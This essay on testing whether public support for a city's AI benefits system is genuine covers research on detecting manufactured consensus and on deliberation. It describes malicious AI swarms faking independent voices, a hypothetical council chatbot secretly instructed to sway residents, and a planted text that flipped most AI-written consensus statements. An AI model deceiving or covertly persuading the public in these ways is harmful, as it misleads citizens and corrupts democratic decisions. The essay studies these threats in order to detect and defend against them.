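In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* about software that could imitate a whole community. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal. The agents vary their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

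The article's main concern is what it calls "synthetic consensus". A swarm could plant one story in many separate communities and like its own posts, making it look as if most people agreed. Because the voices would seem independent, people would treat the agreement as stronger evidence than it was. In Kish's formula, they would count n voices when the effective number was close to one.

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan live activity for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns" and open their detectors to public audit. They prefer this to judging individual posts because nobody has to decide what is true. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of their article, refers at one point to detecting "statistically unlikely consensus". That would be a worse test than looking for evidence that accounts are secretly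 acting together, because genuine consensus can also be unusual. For example, 95% of residents might object to a plan that would cut off their heating.

Even coordination is an ambiguous sign of manufactured agreement, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Genuine grassroots movements often act in bursts, and attackers could train a swarm to resemble one. People might also openly use personal AI tools to take part despite a language barrier or a lack of time.

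The article warns about AI swarms but does not estimate how many exist or test a way to detect them, and it describes the harms as "conditional claims". As a reason for doubt, it cites Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the limits of such human-run campaigns. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) offers some support from a simulation in which coordinated AI agents shifted the balance of opinion even though each message looked ordinary, but people may not react as simulated users do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) leaves it to future research to find a testable definition of swarms and learn when they become influential.

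Schroeder and colleagues also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, but when Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a language model to simulate the genuine channels as well as the campaign, every detector failed. By the software's measure, the simulated channels' posts were about 40 times more similar to one another than real channels' posts, so the campaign no longer stood out. Some of the simulated channels also repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the software then flagged many of those channels as members of the campaign.

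### Uniformity without an organiser

Something similar could happen in a real consultation if many residents ask a few similar chatbots for help. Their comments might make the same points in the same order even though no one had organised the residents. Using different companies' chatbots might not prevent this. In Kohli's test, models from different families shared almost as many mistakes as models from the same family.

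*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for *New York Times* debates with essays by five AI models on the same questions. Among the human essays, 65.3% made a main argument that no other writer in the debate had made, compared with 3.4% for the AI models. Asking a model for a varied set of essays helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. The newspaper probably chose its writers partly because they disagreed, so residents' own comments would be less varied than these essays.

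People who use AI may keep their own ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies compare text written only by AI with text written only by people. Experiments in which people write with AI have found smaller effects. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people. The average similarity of their ideas, where 1 means identical, was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 for people with one AI assistant, and 0.737 for people with two assistants that ran on different models and had different roles. One assistant narrowed the range of ideas slightly, and two may have prevented this, although the difference between one and two assistants was not statistically significant.

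AI can also blur the positions people take. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive AI use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But the participants chose how much to use the AI, so those with weaker opinions may have been more likely to let it write for them. If AI use did cause the increase, a consultation could receive thousands of neutral comments from residents who have firm views.

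Other experiments found no narrowing, or found that the range of arguments widened. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked small groups to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot introduced arguments that nobody had raised. In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot made 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average rose from 15.4 to 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator, and to 16.6 when it was labelled as an AI moderator. The bot did not reliably broaden the arguments when it posed as an ordinary participant. It worked from a list of arguments that the researchers had collected from 66 experts, so a chatbot that chose its own arguments might broaden the discussion less.

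*DeliberationBench* measured opinions instead of arguments. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Opinions among those who discussed policy became slightly more spread out, but the change was not significantly different from that in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. Opinions did not converge even though the six models influenced people in very similar ways. So far, there is better evidence that AI narrows what people write than that it narrows what they think. A council that receives repetitive comments should not assume that residents' opinions have converged.

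It can also compare the comments for and against the plan. If residents are all using the same few chatbots, both sets should become more repetitive, whereas a covert campaign for the plan should mainly affect the comments in favour. The comparison fails if one side uses chatbots more than the other, so the consultation form should ask people whether AI helped them write.

### What a flagged consultation means

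Even a good test can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 5% of consultations have been manipulated. A test flags 90% of the manipulated ones, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 consultations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

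Only 45 of the 140 flagged consultations, or 32%, are manipulated. The test is more useful for reassurance, since only 5 of the 860 consultations it passes, or 0.6%, are manipulated. These results depend heavily on the assumption that 5% of all consultations are manipulated, and nobody knows the real rate. If a whistleblower's evidence had already put the probability of manipulation at 50%, a flag would raise it to 90%.

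A second test can help, but only if it makes different mistakes. If the two tests had the same error rates but made their errors independently, 81% of the consultations that both flagged would be manipulated. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the figure would stay at 32%. Several of the signs are likely to give false alarms together. Suppose the city's AI system wrongly refuses 300 claims in one week. Thousands of comments arrive within hours, most make the same complaint, claimants and homeowners suddenly agree, and support collapses. An analyst who missed the news could count these as four signs of manipulation, when they appeared because residents had all noticed the same mistake.

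A union's open campaign could also set off the timing and wording tests, because its purpose is to get people to speak together. The council should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate who sent the comments, who paid for the campaign, and what its organisers told people.

The investigation also has to allow for tests whose error rates differ between groups. Suppose a test wrongly flags 30% of genuine consultations in which a close-knit group dominates, but only 2% of other genuine consultations. With the same 5% base rate and 90% sensitivity, the chance that a flagged consultation was manipulated would be 14% in the first case and 70% in the second. An official who treated both flags alike would most often accuse people who had merely organised themselves well.

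## Testing whether support survives information, debate and a secret vote

A flagged consultation gives the council a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what residents would think without the suspected influence. To learn that, researchers have to change what people know, encounter or risk, usually for a randomly chosen group, and see whether their support changes.

### Balanced information and the opposing case

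In the simplest experiment, a random half of respondents read a balanced briefing before giving their opinion, while the other half read something of similar length on another subject, such as library hours. The difference between the groups' answers shows how much support depended on missing facts. For example, Chinese students' support for the social credit system fell when they read about repression.

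A briefing won't show whether people are saying yes out of fear, because a claimant who worries about the benefits office may say yes whatever she has read. The result also depends on who wrote the briefing. The council could test two versions, one drafted by supporters of the plan and one by opponents. If support were 44% after one and 57% after the other, it would depend too much on the drafting for either figure to count as informed support.

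Even a fair summary may omit the argument that would have changed someone's mind, so a pollster can show people the best case against their own view. Both supporters and opponents need to read an opposing case. Suppose one person in ten switches after reading one. If only the 620 supporters do so, support falls from 62% to 56%. If the 380 opponents also read the best case for the plan, 38 of them switch to supporting it, and support falls only to 60%.

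If support survives a strong opposing case, it probably didn't depend on people hearing only one side. A collapse in support is harder to interpret, since a skilled writer can change minds with selective or false claims.

### Disclosing who tried to influence people

Disclosure can reveal support that people would withdraw if they knew where it came from. But some residents may turn against the plan only out of anger at the council's secrecy. To separate the two reactions, the pollster can make the disclosure to a random half of chatbot users and a random half of everyone else.

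Suppose disclosure lowers support from 80% to 66% among users and from 54% to 48% among non-users. Non-users never talked to the chatbot, so their 6-point fall probably reflects anger or distrust. The further 8-point fall among users may come from discounting what they read in the chatbot's answers. But users may also be angrier, because the council deceived them. With 300 users and 700 non-users, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the city would need a much larger sample.

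Disclosure also leaves out any influence that nobody has discovered, and people who have forgotten where they heard an argument may not think to reconsider it.

### Repeat interviews and time without the chatbot

Interviewing the same people again weeks later can reveal guesses and short-lived persuasion. For example, the AI systems that outperformed expert debaters lost most of their effect on opinions within 5 to 10 months. A repeat interview won't reveal influence that lasts or continues between interviews. People who drop out may also differ from those who answer again.

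A *holdout* experiment tests an AI system's continuing influence by keeping a random group of users away from it for a time. The city could pay some users to avoid its chatbot for a month, then compare their opinions with those of people who kept using it. This would probably underestimate the effect, because opinions don't revert immediately. If about 40% of the shift remained after a month, as it did with GPT-4o, the comparison would show only about 60% of the chatbot's influence. Some people would also switch to another chatbot, which might have a similar slant.

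As more people use AI, it becomes harder to find a comparison group. People who still avoid chatbots are unusual, and Annenberg's survey found that non-users already expected worse effects from AI in government than users did. Non-users also talk to users and read text that AI helped to write. If a chatbot raises support by 10 points among its users, and their conversations raise it by 4 points among non-users, comparing the two groups will show an effect of only 6 points. If the influence spread equally to everyone, the comparison would show no effect.

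The council can reduce this problem for its own chatbot by recording opinions before the launch and then opening the service in randomly chosen neighbourhoods first. It can't do this for a chatbot that most residents already use. Researchers could still randomly assign people to versions of that chatbot with different instructions. That would measure the effect of the instructions but not the effect of living in a city where nearly everyone uses AI.

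### Real choices and secret ballots

A survey answer has little effect on the respondent, so the council could also let claimants choose between the AI system and an official. This would identify people who support the system in general but don't want it to handle their own claim. Both options need similar waiting times, and neither should be the default, so that the choice reflects what claimants prefer. If 90% of claimants stay with the AI system when leaving requires a form, but only 40% pick it when everyone has to choose, most of the 90% stayed out of inertia.

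The benefits office would see each choice, so being able to opt out doesn't help claimants who fear the office. Opt-outs also don't show what residents think if they will never submit a claim, or whether the people choosing know how often the system makes mistakes.

A secret ballot removes much of the pressure from officials and neighbours, if voters trust it. The council could print ballots in one colour for residents who had read the briefing and another for those who hadn't, and publish only the totals for each colour. The groups have to be large, because if all 12 claimants in one group voted no, everyone would know how each had voted. Like a list experiment, a ballot can't detect covert influence.

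### A deliberative poll on AI in Norway

A *deliberative poll* surveys people, gives them briefing material, lets them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. A *citizens' assembly* usually meets for longer and writes recommendations, which makes it better at finding conditions and compromises but worse at measuring changes of opinion. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) gives the typical size of an assembly as 50 to 200 people.

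The closest parallel to the city's plan is a Norwegian deliberative poll on AI in government. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked about three uses: choosing which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work, deciding where refugees should settle, and deciding which prisoners should get parole. The Research Council of Norway funded the project, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from NORCE, the institute that hosted the project.

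The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports that the researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and that 207 took part. Of these, 118 deliberated in June or September 2022 and 89 formed a control group. The table shows their average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after |
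|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Support rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points more among participants than among controls. On parole, the average moved from slightly opposed to slightly supportive. Learning about a government AI system can therefore increase support for it, so a council shouldn't assume that informed residents will be more hostile.

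The result may not apply to the whole population, because fewer than 1% of the people drawn took part. About 61% of participants and controls had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. The event combined reading, discussion and hearing from experts, so the comparison can't show which of these changed participants' minds. The sick-leave system would decide only whom to invite to a meeting, which matters much less than deciding whether someone can pay the rent.

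Even a perfectly representative event leaves the rest of the public uninformed. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests using media coverage to spread participants' reasons. The city could then poll residents who didn't take part to see whether those reasons had persuaded them.

### Forums that AI companies commissioned

AI companies have also used deliberation to find out what the public wants. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. In October 2023, Meta ran a forum on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that Meta chose the forum's four countries and that an advisory committee vetted the briefing.

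The polling firm YouGov recruited people from panels that anyone can join. It invited some of those who expressed interest to deliberate and assigned others to a control group that only answered surveys. The controls had also been willing to take part, so they are a better comparison than people who had refused. Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals in video groups and questioned experts.

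| Country | Participants | Controls | Participants who thought AI had a positive impact, before and after | Proposals on which participants' views changed significantly more or less than controls' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 7 |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 56.4% → 61.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 65.8% → 74.6% | 11 |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 49.8% → 54.4% | 4 |

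With 38 proposals and a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about two such changes in each country. The four in the United States are therefore weak evidence that deliberation changed opinion there. The figures for AI's overall impact don't subtract any change in the control group. The share of American participants who had ever used a chatbot also rose from 60% to 71%, so both the discussion and trying a chatbot may have affected their opinions.

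Participants became more favourable towards AI in general but less willing to accept chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. In Brazil, their average rating of that practice started at 5.1 and fell by 1.1 points more than the control group's. A company and a privacy campaigner could each quote a true result from the same weekend and give opposite impressions of what participants thought.

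Meta's forum on AI agents the following year had about 900 participants and 1,000 controls in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembered their past behaviour. Afterwards they understood some facts about AI better but still struggled with technical matters such as why it makes things up.

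In November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on a forum about AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing for the forum's 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but became open to them if users could, for example, approve an action before the agent completed it. A poll that offered only "support" and "oppose" would have missed this condition.

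A company that pays for a forum can limit the questions participants consider, even if it doesn't bias their answers. The 38 proposals in 2023 concerned how chatbots should behave, not whether Meta should release them. Participants could express informed preferences about the product but had no power through the forum to refuse it.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also held a deliberative poll about a proposed role for government. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67. Even if the 52 Colorado participants were a random sample, an estimate based on them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

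### Nesta's assessments of government AI tools

Nesta, a British research foundation, has designed a public assessment for individual AI tools. Nesta first used it on Consult, which a UK government team built to sort responses to public consultations into themes. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 sessions with 144 people in May and June 2025. A recruitment agency chose the participants to broadly reflect the population, and Nesta paid each of them £70 or £90.

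In sessions of about three and a half hours, participants watched videos, discussed the tool's benefits and risks, and answered questions. An independent expert assessed the tool before Nesta wrote the video scripts. The government team that built Consult helped review the scripts for accuracy and balance, although it had an interest in the result.

At the end, 60% felt positive about the tool, 22% neutral and 18% negative. Only 42% were comfortable with its risks, and 34% were not. More than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the tool after hearing about its protections. A council that published only the 60% figure would leave out these reservations.

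Participants' trust in public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%. Nesta describes no control group, so some people may simply have answered differently the second time or wanted to please their hosts. The 60% can't be compared with an earlier figure, because participants rated the tool only after learning about it.

Participants liked that Consult leaves decisions to people, and 85% chose human oversight as one of their most important safeguards. Their support therefore shouldn't be read as support for a system that refuses benefit claims. Nesta says that a significant change to the tool, such as removing human checks, would require a new assessment. This would stop a department from using approval of a cautious system to justify a riskier one. Nesta planned to assess another tool, Magic Notes, in autumn 2025.

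### AI as a mediator

Deliberation is expensive, but AI could make it available to many more people. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, a language model that mediates discussions. Groups of about five people in Britain wrote down their opinions, and the model drafted statements of their common ground. Participants chose one statement, criticised it and then selected a final version. According to the summary in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and thought the AI's statements reflected minority views better.

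People can endorse such a statement without consenting to a plan. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground can consist of propositions people accept for the sake of a conversation without believing them. Residents might all endorse "claims should be faster and fair" while disagreeing about whether AI should decide claims, so the council would have to ask about the plan separately.

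AI mediation also takes participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, however quickly the AI works. It suggests sending AI representatives to deliberate instead, which would save that time, but a representative's agreement would again be only a prediction of what the person might accept.

### Accepting a decision after losing

People can consent to a decision they dislike if they accept how it was made, which political scientists call *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could encourage it among 181 Americans who voted on three employment policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some first told an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Some also saw a picture of the crowd, with each person's predicted support for the policy, and could listen to recordings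 of people explaining their experiences.

The researchers told everyone that the decision had gone against them. Seeing the crowd raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, but didn't significantly change support for the policies. The increase in trust was only about 0.18 among people who had also given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing.

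This is encouraging for a council that wants opponents to accept a fair vote without pretending to agree. But the researchers had chosen which people to show so that the crowd's average matched the announced result. Participants who supported a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it, and opponents saw a crowd that leaned in favour. The recordings were real, but the selection created the majority, and people trusted the decision more after seeing the crowd. One participant doubted the voting figures but became convinced that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. A dishonest council could use the same method to make a rigged decision seem legitimate, so increased trust in a process is not evidence that the process deserves it.

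### Finding agreement without writing it

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland propose that AI should discover agreement among positions people have written, not generate the agreement itself. Pol.is, an online discussion tool, works roughly this way. Participants vote on one another's statements, and software groups people by how they voted. If a statement wins support on both sides, the council can find its author and count the votes.

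Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe another division of labour, in which people write and revise a policy while AI predicts how previously interviewed people would respond. In a trial with 44 students, hearing the interviewees' voices improved participants' reported understanding of other perspectives. The predictions could help someone draft a compromise, though real residents would still have to vote on it.

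The proposal gives up compromises that a model might find and that nobody in the group has thought of. Software could also still influence the result, because it has to decide which statements each person sees, and residents may have used similar chatbots to write them. Enríquez and colleagues themselves warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views.

There is now direct evidence that consensus statements written by AI can be manipulated. Gudiño-Rosero reports that, in tests with opinions from the Habermas Machine experiment, a single planted text changed the direction of 57.9% of the statements, for example from disagreement to agreement. Defences reduced this to 20.2%, but they also changed about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything. The statements were most vulnerable when opinion was evenly divided, which is when a council would most want help finding agreement.

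The tests used relatively small models, so the rates may differ for stronger ones. A council can protect itself without relying on any model's resistance by publishing the original comments beside the summary and letting participants reject the summary in a secret vote. It could also regenerate the summary with each comment left out in turn. If removing one comment reverses the conclusion, someone should investigate, although a reversal can happen innocently in a small, evenly divided group.

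### Four figures for one city

Suppose the city combines some of these methods. It randomly assigns residents to groups and gets these invented results:

| Residents | Method | Support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Direct question | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2,000 | List experiment | 52% | 43–61% |
| 1,000 | Balanced briefing, then direct question | 44% | 41–47% |
| The same 1,000 briefed residents | Direct question two months later | 46% | 43–49% |

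The clearest result is that, among residents asked directly, support was 18 points lower for those who had been briefed. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the briefing was fair, the original 62% overstated informed support, and the council can't claim that most informed residents back the plan. The 10-point gap between the direct question and the list experiment is less certain, and may reflect fear, artificial deflation or chance.

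Subtracting 10 points for concealment and 18 for missing information, which would put true support at 34%, could count some people twice. If the list estimate is right, 100 of every 1,000 residents say they support the plan but privately oppose it. After the briefing, 180 fewer of every 1,000 say they support it, and that drop may include some of the same 100 people.

If the briefing explained how the city protects claimants' answers, all 100 might have felt safe enough to admit their opposition. Only the other 80 of the 180 who switched would have changed their minds, and private support after the briefing would be 44%. If the 100 were still afraid, they would have kept saying yes. All 180 who switched would have changed their minds, and private support would be 34%. The four figures are consistent with both accounts and with anything in between. If artificial deflation caused part of the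 10-point gap, fewer people were hiding their opposition, and the lower end of the range would be above 34%.

The council also can't treat the figures as successive steps, with fear explaining the 10-point drop from 62% to 52% and ignorance explaining the 8-point drop from 52% to 44%. That breakdown would be correct only if the briefing had ended all concealment. To find out whether it had, the council could brief another 1,000 residents and hold a secret ballot among them. Provided they trusted the ballot's secrecy, support would be about 44% if the briefing had removed the fear and about 34% if it hadn't, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

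The rise from 44% to 46% after two months could be due to chance. If 100 people switched to supporting the plan and 80 switched away from it, the change would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the rise itself. In that case, 180 people would have changed their minds even though support rose by only two points.

The 46% also does not prove that the briefing's effect lasted. To test that, the council would have to interview the unbriefed residents again too. If bad news about the system had meanwhile cut their support from 62% to 54%, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 18 points to 8. The briefing's effect would have more than halved, although support among the people who read it had barely changed.

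None of the four figures isolates the influence of the secretly instructed chatbot. The briefing may have corrected some of what the chatbot told people, but it also taught ordinary facts to residents who had never used the chatbot. To separate these two effects, the city would need to add the disclosure test or randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot. It would also need to recruit more claimants, because each group of 1,000 includes only about 100, too few to show whether people who depend on the system responded like everyone else.
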